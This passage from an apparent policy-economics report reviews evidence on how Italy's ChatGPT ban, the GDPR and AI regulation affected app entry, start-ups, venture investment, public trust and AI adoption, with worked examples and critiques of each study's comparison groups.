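Some Italians tried to get round the ban, most simply by using a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with a weighted combination of other EU countries and found a jump in Google searches about VPNs on Monday 3 April, the first working day of the ban. On a scale where 100 is the highest level in the period, searches were 52 points above what the comparison predicted. Searches returned to normal over the next three days, probably because people had found what they needed.

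Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked at Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from. About 9 percent more Italians used its harder-to-block entry points, called bridges, that week than the comparison predicted, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed. Neither Tor use nor VPN searches measure how many people reached ChatGPT. The search scale is relative to Italy's peak, so 52 points could represent few people, and someone who searches for a VPN may never install one.

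Still, the searches show that some people wanted ChatGPT enough to go to some trouble for it, just after a data breach and a public warning from the regulator. Their obstacle was the ban, and any distrust they felt was too weak to stop them. A VPN would not have eased worries about OpenAI, because it hides a user's location but not what they type into the chatbot. Anyone who used one to reach ChatGPT before 28 April did so without the protections the Garante was demanding.

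The number of people who evade a ban on a product doesn't show how many others distrust it. Suppose that 20 people in 100 used ChatGPT before the ban, 30 avoided it because they distrusted it, and 50 had no use for it. If 10 of the 20 users turned to VPNs, searches for VPNs would jump. The jump would be the same if 5 or 60 people distrusted ChatGPT instead of 30, because people who had avoided it had no reason to look for a way around the ban.

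The evidence also leaves out most organisations. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on their networks, so evasion probably happened mainly on private devices. A company unwilling to break the rules to use ChatGPT may have cared a good deal whether the regulator allowed it, even if its staff did not.

Testing whether regulation increases uptake by building trust would require data from the weeks after 28 April, when people who had stayed away could first choose a ChatGPT with an opt-out from training. Kreitmeir and Raschky's data end before then. Even with later data, neighbouring countries would not make a clean comparison group, because OpenAI made the changes available across Europe and, as ANSA (2023) reported, gave some of the new information to users outside Europe too.

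## How the GDPR changed entry, investment and market shares

After the GDPR took effect, developers released far fewer new apps, fewer companies started up in the British industries that the regulator watched most closely, and American investors led fewer deals with European start-ups. Most of this evidence supports the entry-cost argument. The best-known figure, that the law removed a third of the apps on Google's store, is the least reliable because Google may have removed many of those apps itself.

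### Missing apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on the Google Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number available rose to 2.8 million in late 2017, then fell by almost a million, or about 32 percent, by the end of 2018. About 100,000 apps normally disappeared each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect. Developers released 47.2 percent fewer new apps afterwards, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 30 to 60 percent.

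Users lost little from the exits, because the apps that disappeared accounted for only 3.3 percent of total use. Their owners knew what each app earned and withdrew the ones that didn't justify the work of complying. Developers planning a new app have to guess what it will earn, so a law that raises their costs and cuts their expected advertising revenue will stop some projects that would have become popular as well as some that would have failed.

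How much users lose when apps are never launched depends on how well developers can predict which apps will succeed. If they could predict this perfectly, the GDPR would stop only apps that would have failed. If they couldn't predict it at all, the number of popular apps would fall by 47.2 percent, the same as the number of new apps. The table applies the results to 1,000 new apps, of which roughly 200 would normally reach 10,000 installations within a year and 50 would reach 100,000.

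| | Before the law | After, if success were fully predictable | After, if it were pure chance | After, as estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New apps | 1,000 | 528 | 528 | 528 |
| Reach 10,000 installations | 200 | 200 | 106 | 113 |
| Reach 100,000 installations | 50 | 50 | 26 | 30 |

The estimates are close to what pure chance would produce. Relative to the number of Android users, the smaller groups of apps released after the GDPR also attracted 45.3 percent less use than earlier groups had at the same age.

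### What the missing apps were worth

To value this loss, Janßen and colleagues estimated how readily users replace one app with another. They measured this with *σ*, which is 1 if apps are perfect substitutes and lower if they are more distinct, and estimated it at 0.36. If the remaining apps are a random selection, consumer surplus in their model is roughly proportional to *N* to the power of (1 − *σ*), where *N* is the number of apps that remain. With 52.8 percent of apps left, the share of surplus that remains is 0.528^0.64 ≈ 0.66, a loss of about a third. The full model gives a loss of 32 percent.

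This is a forecast for the long run, when every app on the store dates from after the GDPR. It does not measure what users lost in 2018 or 2019. It is also sensitive to the assumptions:

| Assumption | Long-run loss of consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 32% |
| Developers can predict success slightly | 17.5% |
| Apps are much closer substitutes (*σ* = 0.75) | about 13% |
| The law removes a third of apps instead of 47.2% | about 20% |

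The second row fits the data better than the baseline. More apps reached 100,000 installations than chance would imply, and Janßen and colleagues calculate that a correlation of only 0.12 between predicted and actual quality would explain the difference. Even a correlation that small nearly halves the estimated loss, so "a third" is best read as an upper estimate.

Fewer apps might be an improvement if many new ones merely took users from existing ones. Janßen and colleagues found that there would have been too many apps before the GDPR if users valued them at less than 28 percent of the baseline estimate. At the baseline, the loss from having fewer apps is $28.74 per user per year, though they have little confidence in the dollar figure. They put the benefit of less intrusive apps at between $1.13 and $11.25. If developers can predict success slightly, the loss shrinks proportionally, to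 about $16, which is still larger than the benefit.

### Google's own clear-out

Janßen and colleagues could not find a group of apps unaffected by the GDPR. In the year after it took effect, 42.1 percent of apps by EU developers disappeared, as did between 37.7 and 50 percent of apps by developers in Israel, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and Taiwan. The researchers conclude that the law had effects worldwide, but Google removing apps worldwide would have produced the same pattern.

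Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) argued that Google's own removal of apps was the more likely cause. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical requirements, and the researchers say it then removed outdated apps on a large scale for the first time in the store's ten years. They add that Google was also acting against apps that used sensitive data without a privacy policy. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day in late March 2018, two months before the GDPR applied. Thousands of developers acting separately are unlikely to have chosen the same day. About half a million more apps had gone by the end of April.

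Some of the evidence that the GDPR caused apps to disappear fits a purge by Google equally well. Apps that asked for sensitive permissions were almost twice as likely to disappear within a quarter as those that did not (29.7 against 15.6 percent), and the apps that disappeared had received fewer updates. A costly privacy law would drive out such apps, but Google would also remove them if it were targeting intrusive and outdated software. The Oxford researchers cannot determine which explanation is right either, because they have no count of Google's removals. They also date part of the purge to 2018 because that is when the number of apps fell, which assumes what they are trying to show.

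The number of apps in Apple's App Store fell only slightly between the second and third quarters of 2018, from 2.03 to 1.96 million, continuing an earlier decline. This is some evidence that the GDPR was not the main cause of the exits from Google's store. It is not decisive, because Apple charges developers $99 a year and had always removed outdated apps, so it had fewer abandoned apps that a new law could cause to exit.

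The number of new apps, by contrast, fell by half on both stores. The Oxford researchers suggest that Google's stricter review reduced entry, but this can't explain the fall at Apple. The finding on entry is therefore more credible than the one on exits. It still rests on a comparison over time, and a general slowdown in the app business could have had the same effect. Entry had begun to fall before the GDPR applied, which could mean either that developers were anticipating it or that the market was maturing.

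The most direct evidence comes from a 2019 survey of 650 German app developers by Janßen and colleagues. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed anyone who had left the business. It confirms that the GDPR led developers to remove some apps and not to launch others, but it doesn't show what share of all apps this involved.

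### New firms in closely watched British industries

Most new businesses never publish an app. Koutroumpis, Ravasan and Tarannum (2022), in *(Under) Investment in Cyber Skills and Data Protection Enforcement*, studied company formation across the British economy. They used over 5,000 actions by the Information Commissioner's Office, the national data protection regulator, to identify the industries it dealt with most. They compared these industries with less exposed ones in the same local areas, before and after two legal changes.

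The first change, in 2015, made it easier for the regulator to fine firms under the rules on electronic communications. The second, a 2018 law, put the GDPR into effect in the United Kingdom and raised the maximum fine from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover.

| Change in exposed industries relative to others | After the 2015 reform | After the 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| New firms as a share of all firms (average 12%) | −0.6 points, not significant | −1.4 points |
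| Closing firms as a share of all firms (average 7%) | +0.9 points | +0.7 points |
| Share of job adverts asking for cybersecurity skills | +26% | +52% |

Koutroumpis and colleagues summarise these results as a fall of up to 12 percent in entry and a rise of up to 13 percent in exit. The fall in entry followed the GDPR, but the 13 percent rise in exit followed the earlier reform. After 2018, exit was about 10 percent higher than before either reform.

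The job adverts suggest that the law also did some of what legislators wanted. Companies tend to spend too little on preventing data breaches because their customers bear much of the harm, and the threat of fines gave them a reason to spend more. But not all of them could afford to. After 2018, demand for security staff doubled among firms with plenty of cash and stagnated among firms with little. A new company competing for the same specialists would probably find it even harder to hire them.

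The less exposed industries also had to obey the GDPR, so the comparison measures the additional effect of close scrutiny rather than the full effect of the law. The data also run to 2020, when the pandemic hit some industries much harder than others.

### Venture capital

Start-ups often need outside money before they have customers, so investors' decisions affect entry early. According to Johnson's review, Jia, Jin and Wagman found that the number of venture capital deals in the EU fell by 26 percent relative to the United States after the GDPR took effect. The fall was largest for early-stage companies, companies that use a lot of data or sell to consumers, and companies in health care and finance.

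The United States is an imperfect comparison because investors can move money there. Suppose that each region has 100 deals and the GDPR shifts 13 of them from the EU to the United States. The EU then has 87 deals and the United States has 113, a gap of 26, although the EU has lost only 13. Such a comparison could therefore overstate the EU's loss even if it measured the gap accurately.

Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, added a comparison between industries that depend heavily on data and those that do not. Suppose funding rounds in Europe fall by 10 percent in data-heavy industries and rise by 5 percent in others, while in the United States they rise by 12 and 8 percent. The estimate is (−10 − 5) − (12 − 8) = −19 percentage points. This method, called triple difference, accounts for anything that affected all European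 start-ups, such as a weak economy, and anything that affected data businesses everywhere, such as a privacy scandal. It does not account for money moving from European data companies to American ones.

They found that funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2 percent in Europe's data-heavy industries, relative to the comparison groups. American investors also became less likely to lead a group of investors or invest alone. The lead investor usually evaluates the company and organises the deal, so a young European firm could lose expertise as well as money.

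NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) summarises an earlier version of the study, which covered 97,717 deals from 2014 to 2019. EU deals led by American investors fell by 21 percent relative to American deals, and the amount invested fell by 13 percent. Investment by Europeans did not fall by a statistically significant amount. Companies raising money for the first time lost more than those that had raised it before. The fall in American investment eased over time, partly because American investors joined deals led by Europeans, who knew the local rules. Some of the lasting effect may therefore be on who leads deals rather than whether they happen. Two of the researchers acknowledged support from the Data Catalyst Institute.

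New regulation doesn't always deter investors. In a master's thesis, *The impact of markets in crypto-assets regulation on venture capital funding*, Soares (2026) compared European cryptocurrency start-ups that came under the EU's new rules for crypto-assets with similar firms in California, Hong Kong and Singapore. The rules raised quarterly venture funding by 7 to 9 percent relative to those places. Funding for late-stage companies rose by 14 to 17 percent, while early-stage funding showed no significant change. One plausible reason is that legal recognition is most valuable to a firm that already has a business to license. The result is tentative, since a change in crypto rules in any of the comparison places could distort it, but it suggests that a rule can attract investment to a sector without helping new firms.

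### The cost of holding data

Because firms do not report what the GDPR adds to their cost of storing data, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) inferred it in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* from how much storage and computing power firms bought from a large cloud provider between 2015 and 2021. They first estimated how firms adjust their mix of storage and computing when prices change. After the GDPR, European firms cut back on storage more than on computing, and neither prices nor the trend among similar American firms explained the shift. This suggests that storing data had become more expensive for European firms in ways not reflected in the provider's prices.

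The first version of the study estimated that this hidden cost was equivalent to a 20 percent tax on data storage, and a February 2026 revision put it at 22.4 percent on average. The effect on total costs is much smaller, because firms spend far more on computing than on storage, and far more on staff and equipment than on either.

| Industry | Increase in the cost of data | Increase in production costs |
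|---|---|---|
| Software | 28.1% | 0.62% |
| Services | 20.3% | 0.16% |
| Manufacturing | 15.3% | 0.08% |

Across all EU firms in these industries, the increase totals 18.1 billion euros a year, but the added cost for a single firm would rarely drive it out of business. Larger firms faced smaller increases in the cost of data, which fits the entry-cost argument, although Demirer and colleagues call this evidence suggestive.

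More importantly, their method cannot detect fixed compliance costs, which the entry-cost argument mainly depends on. A firm that has to hire a data protection officer pays the same salary whether it stores one gigabyte or a thousand, so the expense does not change how much it stores.

Johnson cites a survey in which 74 percent of small and medium-sized organisations had spent more than $100,000 on compliance. He also reviews a survey by Bessen and colleagues, in which AI start-ups said they had created new positions, moved resources and deleted data because of the GDPR.

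Company accounts show a more modest effect. Koski and Valmari compared nearly 267,000 European and American firms and found no significant change in profit margins overall, but a 1.9 percent reduction in data-intensive industries. Because their data end in 2018, these results mostly reflect the cost of preparing for the GDPR.

The law also created business for some new firms. By 2023 there were 368 suppliers of privacy technology, almost eight times as many as in 2017. This is an increase in entry, although other companies fund it through their spending on compliance.

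### Market shares among website suppliers

Most websites rely on outside technology suppliers to place advertisements, count visitors or host videos. The GDPR made it legally risky to pass visitors' data to these suppliers. Two studies in Johnson's review (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg; Peukert and colleagues) found that the supplier market became more concentrated immediately after the law took effect. Websites dropped suppliers and were more likely to keep the large ones. Google, the biggest, lost less business than its competitors, so its market share grew.

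Concentration can rise in this way even if every supplier loses customers. Suppose one large supplier serves 60 websites and four small ones serve 10 each. The sum of their squared percentage market shares, a measure of concentration, is 60² + 4 × 10² = 4,000. If each supplier then loses 3 websites, the large one has 57 and the small ones have 7 each. The large supplier's share rises from 60 to 67 percent, and the concentration measure rises to about 4,770. A privacy regulator would welcome the reduction in data sharing, but a competition regulator would worry about the large supplier's greater share of the market.

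Concentration seems to have increased because websites preferred larger suppliers. A website owner who must answer for a supplier's conduct may feel safer with an established company, even if a smaller one handles data just as carefully. Certification might reduce this advantage by giving small suppliers a way to prove that they comply. Economists had expected consent to help large companies, because people might agree more readily to share data with a name they know. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found no evidence that this increased concentration, probably because websites rarely display the list of suppliers prominently.

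Websites went back to their old number of suppliers within months, so the finding on concentration is strong evidence only about the first weeks. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg also found that websites dropped suppliers and concentration rose around both a change in the industry's consent system in late 2020 and the French regulator's enforcement deadline for websites in April 2021. A coincidence in May 2018 would not explain these later increases. They suggest that the threat of enforcement increases concentration, and that the effect may fade when the threat does.

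Among websites that French users could visit, those outside Europe with few European visitors cut more suppliers in response to the GDPR than those with mostly European visitors. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg attribute this to the fines, which depend on worldwide revenue. A site with few European users earns little from their data but risks the same fine as a site with equal revenue that depends on them.

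### How sound the comparisons are

The studies that most clearly support the entry-cost argument do not always have the best comparison groups:

| Finding | Comparison | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Data became 22.4% more expensive (Demirer and colleagues) | American firms that operate only at home | Omits fixed costs and multinational firms |
| 19.2% fewer rounds with only American investors (Jin and colleagues) | Less data-heavy industries, in Europe and the United States | Money may have moved to the comparison group |
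| 12% lower entry in exposed British industries (Koutroumpis and colleagues) | Less exposed industries in the same areas | The law covers both groups |
| 26% fewer EU venture deals (Jia, Jin and Wagman) | The United States | Also captures other changes in Europe's economy |
| More concentration among website suppliers (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg; Peukert and colleagues) | The market before May 2018 | Reliable only for the short term |
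| 47.2% fewer new apps (Janßen and colleagues) | Earlier quarters | A worldwide slowdown would look the same |
| A third of apps gone (Janßen and colleagues) | Earlier quarters | Google's own removals |

The first three have reasonably sound comparison groups. Demirer and colleagues have the best one, because a purely domestic American firm has few European customers and little reason to follow European law, but their study measures costs, not entry. Among the studies of entry, the British one has the best comparison group, and it finds a fall of 12 percent, compared with 47 percent in the app study. The two cover different markets, and apps probably depend more on personal data than the average British business does, but the British figure is a safer guide to the effect on new firms in general.

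Comparing EU countries provides another check, because the same law applies in all of them but some regulators have a stricter reputation. Several of the studies Johnson reviews, including those on venture deals and website suppliers, found larger effects in countries where firms considered the regulator strict, such as Germany and Sweden, than where they considered it lax, such as Bulgaria and Greece. A Europe-wide recession would not produce this pattern unless it was worse in the strict countries. The measure of strictness is rough, since it comes from a 2008 survey.

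### What patents can show

*Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) uses patent data to challenge the view that European regulation holds back innovation. It examines the GDPR, the European Green Deal and the AI Act, using 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office. The GDPR is the most useful of the three for isolating the effect of regulation, because the EU accompanied the other two with large subsidies. For the GDPR, the paper counts about 120,000 patents in computer security and cryptography, and compares the yearly average for 2015 to 2017 with that for 2019 to 2022.

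| Growth in privacy-related patents | EU | United States | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applications | +22.6% | +47.4% | −24.8 points |
| Applications involving several countries | +70.9% | +44.2% | +26.7 points |

The first row seems to confirm that the EU fell behind, but Tomić and Dragičević argue that simple counts include many patents of little value. To remove these, they kept only applications with applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three, and found that the EU leads. They conclude that the GDPR discouraged minor patents but not important ones.

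That filter measures international cooperation at least as much as quality. A team spread across Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands passes, while an equally good team spread across California, Texas and New York does not. If European researchers began to work across borders more often, the second row would grow rapidly even if their inventions were no better. Counting how often later patents cite each invention would be a better test of quality.

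Tomić and Dragičević also compared the EU with a weighted average of the United States (70 percent) and Japan (30 percent) that had followed the EU's path closely before 2018. Afterwards, the EU's share of privacy patents was 4.6 percentage points lower than this average predicted. To test whether chance could explain the gap, they repeated the exercise for eleven other countries as if each had adopted the GDPR. The EU's result ranked third of twelve, giving a *p*-value of 3/12 = 0.25. With only twelve cases, even ranking first would have given 1/12, or about 0.08, so the test could not have reached the usual 0.05 threshold. The estimated effect is negative, and its lack of statistical significance is not evidence that the GDPR was harmless. Their own checks also cast doubt on whether the EU and its comparators had been moving in parallel before the law.

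Their argument that regulation is not the main reason Europe spends less on research than the United States is better supported. In their analysis of 33 countries, a general index of regulatory strictness explained about 2 percent of the gap, while fragmented capital markets, the mix of industries and public research funding explained most of it. The ratio of European to American business research spending in digital services also did not change abruptly in 2018. But the index covers product markets in general and was not designed to measure privacy law. A rule can also keep out many small firms without changing national research spending much, because large firms do most of the spending.

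Patents are a poor measure of entry because new apps and online shops seldom have anything to patent, and companies that were never founded don't appear in patent data. Established firms can file more patents while the number of new firms falls, so the patent study does not contradict the findings on apps or British start-ups. The GDPR also increases demand for cryptography by requiring companies to protect data. A decline in cryptography patents would therefore have been striking, but their growth is weak evidence of how the law affected businesses that use personal data to make other products.

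When Blind and colleagues surveyed German firms in 2018, 35.0 percent said data protection rules hampered their innovation and 4.7 percent said the rules helped it, according to Johnson. Larger firms seemed more likely than small ones to report either effect. Blind and colleagues also found that innovation became more incremental and less radical after the GDPR, which would favour companies with existing products to improve.

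## Experiments with people who choose or buy AI

Large majorities in many countries want more rules for AI, and many people say laws would make them more comfortable with it. But when people could earn money by picking reliable AI systems, information about quality mostly helped them pick better systems and did not clearly lead them to use AI more often. American managers who read about AI regulation planned to adopt less AI.

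### What people say they want

In late 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, surveyed 3,513 UK residents. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), 72 percent said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent two years earlier. People could choose as many options as they liked from a list of things that might help, and the right to appeal against an AI system's decision came second, at 65 percent. In the press release, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute linked the findings to AI use, calling lack of public trust the greatest barrier to realising AI's potential.

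The largest international survey covers 48,340 people in 47 countries. The University of Melbourne ran it with the accounting firm KPMG, which helped to pay for it. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, report that 70 percent of people think AI needs regulation and 43 percent think the existing rules and safeguards are adequate. In 17 of the countries they could compare the answers with a survey from late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT:

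| Average of 17 countries | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who use AI at work | 54% | 67% |
| People willing to rely on AI systems | 52% | 43% |
| People who see AI systems as trustworthy | 63% | 56% |
| People worried about AI | 49% | 62% |
| People who say AI needs regulation | 71% | 71% |

American surveys from 2026 also show more use and less confidence. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, report that 49 percent of the 5,119 adults the Pew Research Center surveyed in February use chatbots, compared with 33 percent in 2024, although the wording of the question changed in between. The share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62 to 67 percent. In October, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put support for more regulation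 at 66 percent, six points higher than in December 2025. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

### Why a wish for rules does not predict use

AI use grew quickly while trust in AI was falling, which suggests that distrust is not the main obstacle to adoption. Use might have grown faster if trust had held up, but distrust clearly did not stop it. Younger Americans are an extreme case. Adults under 50 are twice as likely as those 50 and older to use ChatGPT (57 versus 28 percent), yet adults under 30 are the most likely to expect AI to harm society. Navigator Research also found that most of the heaviest AI users support more regulation, but a new law could hardly lead them to adopt AI, since they already use it.

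The British survey puts rough limits on how many people a law might bring in. In addition to the 72 percent who said laws would make them more comfortable, it found that 40 percent had used a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Depending on how much these groups overlap, between 32 and 60 percent of the public said laws would make them more comfortable and had never used such a model. The survey doesn't show how many of them stayed away because of distrust, and how many because they had no use for a chatbot. Respondents also didn't have to accept a higher price or a longer wait for new products in return for the law.

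Many of the uses in the survey are also not things that people buy, such as police facial recognition and software that assesses welfare claims. Support for regulating them is weak evidence of what people would choose to use.

Gillespie and colleagues find that people who consider regulation adequate use AI more. The correlation is 0.45, so views on regulation account for about a fifth of the variation in use (0.45² ≈ 0.20). The correlation with trust in AI is stronger, at 0.67, and in their statistical model, confidence in rules and institutions predicts trust better than knowledge of AI or its perceived benefits do. They conclude that effective regulation is important for adoption.

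All of these answers come from the same people at the same time, so the influence could run the other way, and Pew's international survey suggests that some of it does. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that a median of 55 percent of adults in 25 countries trust their own country to regulate AI, from 22 percent in Greece to 89 percent in India. In 19 of the countries, people who were more excited than concerned about AI were also more likely to trust their country to regulate it. Supporters of the governing party were usually more trusting too, although they live under the same AI rules as everyone else.

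Confidence in the rules also has little to do with how much AI law a country has. In the Melbourne survey, 73 percent of Indians thought the safeguards were adequate, compared with 23 percent of Finns. Finland was covered by the EU's AI Act, though the Act's duties did not yet apply, and India had no comparable law. Few people would have known this, since 83 percent of respondents across the 47 countries were not aware of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their own country. Awareness of institutions may be even lower. According to Minderoo's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026), 69 percent of Australians chose strict rules when the only other option was minimal ones, but just 9 percent had heard of the country's AI Safety Institute.

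### Trust labels

A label could help with this lack of awareness, because buyers see it on the product and don't need to follow legislation. In 2023 Scharowski and colleagues tested this in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, with 12 interviews and a survey of 302 people. A label showing that someone had audited an AI system increased both trust and stated willingness to use the system. The effect appeared for both low-stakes and high-stakes uses and was larger for the high-stakes ones. In the interviews, people thought a label could ease worries about privacy and data protection, but it did less for doubts about how well the system worked.

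Who issues the label also seems to matter. Wischnewski and colleagues found in *In Seal We Trust?* (2024) that seals on AI systems did not generally change people's trust, but did raise it among participants who trusted the institution behind the seal. The researchers could not randomly assign people to trust an institution, so this result may only reflect that trusting people trust both the institution and the AI.

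Survey results are mixed on who should certify AI. Gillespie and colleagues asked about eight safeguards that might make people more willing to trust an AI system. Assurance by an independent third party came last, at 74 percent, compared with 84 percent for laws or policies on responsible use. In the United States, where most people doubt the government's ability to regulate AI, Navigator Research found that the public most trusts independent experts outside government and the industry to do it. An official label might therefore work better in some countries than in others.

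In all of this research, people rated AI systems without having to rely on one. But eBay buyers were spending their own money when they saw the site's badge, which raised the chance of a sale by about 8 percent. One experiment on AI paid people for good choices, so it gives a better idea of what they would do.

### A market with ten AI systems

In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) created a lemons problem in an online experiment with 330 people. Each participant faced 30 yes-or-no decisions, ten each on whether a photograph showed skin cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. For every decision, they could answer alone or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned them about ten cents either way.

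Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and bad ones 15 percent. Based on earlier studies, Erlei and colleagues expected people to be right about 55 percent of the time on their own. Participants learned after every decision whether the answer was correct, but then faced ten new systems, so they couldn't find a good one and keep using it.

The experiment varied two things. Either three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, and participants were not told how many. They also saw different amounts of information:

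- **No disclosure:** only the systems' names.
- **Partial disclosure:** each system's accuracy in testing, which was low for two-thirds of the bad systems. The other third tested as well as the good ones.
- **Full disclosure:** test accuracy and the quality of the data behind the system, which together identified every bad one.

The experiment tested each of the first two disclosure levels at all three shares of bad systems, using 50 people for each combination. It tested full disclosure with only 30 people, all of them in the market with nine bad systems.

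The set-up determines how often a participant could expect a correct answer from an AI system. When six systems are bad, for example, four good systems and two bad ones show high accuracy. A participant who picks at random among the systems that show high accuracy has a (4 × 0.90 + 2 × 0.15) / 6 = 65 percent chance of a correct answer.

| Bad systems out of ten | Any system, picked at random | A system with high test accuracy | A system known to be good |
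|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 80.6% | 90% |
| 6 | 45.0% | 65.0% | 90% |
| 9 | 22.5% | 33.8% | 90% |

Someone who is right 55 percent of the time should therefore always use AI when three systems are bad. When six are bad, she should use it only if she can see the test results, and when nine are bad, only under full disclosure. If people behaved like this, partial disclosure would greatly increase the use of AI in the market with six bad systems.

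### Better choices without more use

People used AI less when more of the systems were bad, but they adjusted far too little. Without disclosure, they overestimated the number of bad systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine, and 30 rounds of feedback barely improved their guesses. Seeing test results made them much better at avoiding bad systems but had no detectable effect on how often they used AI.

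| Bad systems out of ten | Decisions handed to AI, with and without test results | Effect of test results on the odds of using AI (95% interval) | Effect on the odds of picking a bad system | Extra correct answers per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | × 1.8 (0.7 to 4.7) | × 0.09 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 48% | × 0.9 (0.5 to 1.7) | × 0.40 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 33% | × 0.9 (0.6 to 1.4) | × 0.45 | 0.3, not significant |

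The intervals in the third column are too wide to support Erlei and colleagues' conclusion that partial disclosure has no effect on how often people use AI, especially in the market with three bad systems, where a considerable increase is possible. The effect on which systems people chose is much more certain.

Choice and use can come apart because the share of correct answers depends on both:

correct answers = *d* × *a* + (1 − *d*) × *s*

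Let *d* be the share of decisions handed to AI, *a* the accuracy of the chosen systems, and *s* the person's own accuracy. In the market with six bad systems, *d* was 0.48. Assuming *s* is 0.55, if test results raise *a* from 0.45 to 0.65, the share of correct answers rises from 50 to 60 percent with no change in *d*. The measured gain was 8 points. A researcher who measured only adoption, *d*, would conclude that disclosure had achieved nothing.

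A safety rule can work well without increasing the use of AI, so a government that promises more use may be disappointed, and flat adoption figures don't show that the rule failed. People can even use AI too much. Participants facing nine bad systems without full disclosure still handed a third of their decisions to AI, and would have earned more by using it less.

In the market with nine bad systems, full disclosure multiplied the odds of using AI by about 3.6 compared with no disclosure, and people got three more answers right in every ten. This is the best experimental support here for the argument that trust increases uptake, but it comes from an extreme case, in which the information turned AI from a harmful choice into a very good one.

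Even then, people handed over only 57.7 percent of their decisions, although they could see which system was 90 percent accurate. Handing over everything would have earned them 147 more coins on average, the equivalent of about five more correct answers out of 30. Lack of information cannot explain this reluctance, so a disclosure rule would not remove it. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people were overconfident, wanted to stay in control, or still distrusted AI for other reasons. Some may have preferred doing the task to earning another ten cents.

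Erlei and colleagues also suggest that simple disclosure rules may work better than complex, fully detailed reporting, but their results don't really test this. In the only market where they tried both, full disclosure led to three more correct answers in every ten, and partial disclosure added almost none. Full disclosure also meant just two quality ratings per system, which were very easy to read, so the experiment doesn't show what people would do with a hundred-page safety report.

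The simulated market was unusual in other ways. A system that is right 15 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions is far worse than a coin toss, and people could do well by choosing the opposite of its answer. Real products differ less in accuracy, so information about them would probably change fewer choices. Participants also found out immediately whether each answer was right, whereas users may never discover the mistakes of much of the AI they use. Prices were fixed and no supplier could enter, leave or improve its product, so the experiment could not test the entry-cost argument.

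### Managers who read about regulation

Companies that buy AI are in a different position from these participants, because a safety law often gives duties to the firm that uses a system as well as to its developer. Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?*, tested how such duties affect adoption plans. They surveyed more than a thousand American managers in health care, transport and retail, and randomly assigned them to read different texts. All of the managers first read that early adopters of AI were benefiting from it. The comparison group then read that businesses should think about bias, safety, privacy and transparency, with no mention of law. The others read about one of four kinds of regulation:

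- the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that would have required large firms to assess their own AI systems
- the approach of their industry's federal regulator
- existing law on negligence, employment and civil rights, which already applied to AI
- California's new consumer privacy law

The managers then said how many business processes they would adopt AI in over the following year, and the average was 3.4. Reading about the Algorithmic Accountability Act reduced the number by about 16 percent, or roughly half a process. Reading about industry-specific rules had a smaller effect. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers’ choices?*, a summary of the version published in 2022, reports that all four texts reduced planned adoption.

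All four texts also led managers to rate safety as more important, and none increased their concern about layoffs. The effects on ratings of privacy, bias and transparency depended on the text. The experiment did not measure spending on ethics or safety. Three of the four texts led managers to put two to three percentage points more of a hypothetical AI budget into "AI strategy", up from an average of about 15 percent. They took most of that money from employee training and from purchases of AI software from outside suppliers. They also planned to hire more managers.

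Planned adoption fell more in small firms, especially those with revenue below $10 million, which fits the idea that compliance is harder for them. But the Algorithmic Accountability Act would have applied only to firms with revenue of at least $50 million or with data on more than a million consumers, so most of these small firms would have been exempt. Their managers may not have known this, or may have expected the exemption to end. An exemption may therefore do little for adoption unless small firms know it covers them.

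Managers' responses to the text about existing law support a similar point. The text described no new duty or cost, yet managers who read it planned to adopt less AI. They were apparently reacting to a legal risk they had overlooked, and a statute that settled who is liable might reduce that risk. The researchers suggest that clearer rules for each sector could encourage firms to adopt AI. Their results by industry are consistent with this, since regulation reduced planned adoption in health care and retail but not in transport. However, the federal road safety regulator was trying to remove barriers to automated vehicles at the time, so transport managers may have been responding to a friendlier regulator rather than to clearer rules.

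The experiment measures only the costs of regulation, as the researchers acknowledge. The managers were not told that customers might trust a regulated product more, or that the supplier would have to test it before sale. They could also change the plans they gave in the online survey without consequence, a weakness shared by the surveys whose results favour regulation.

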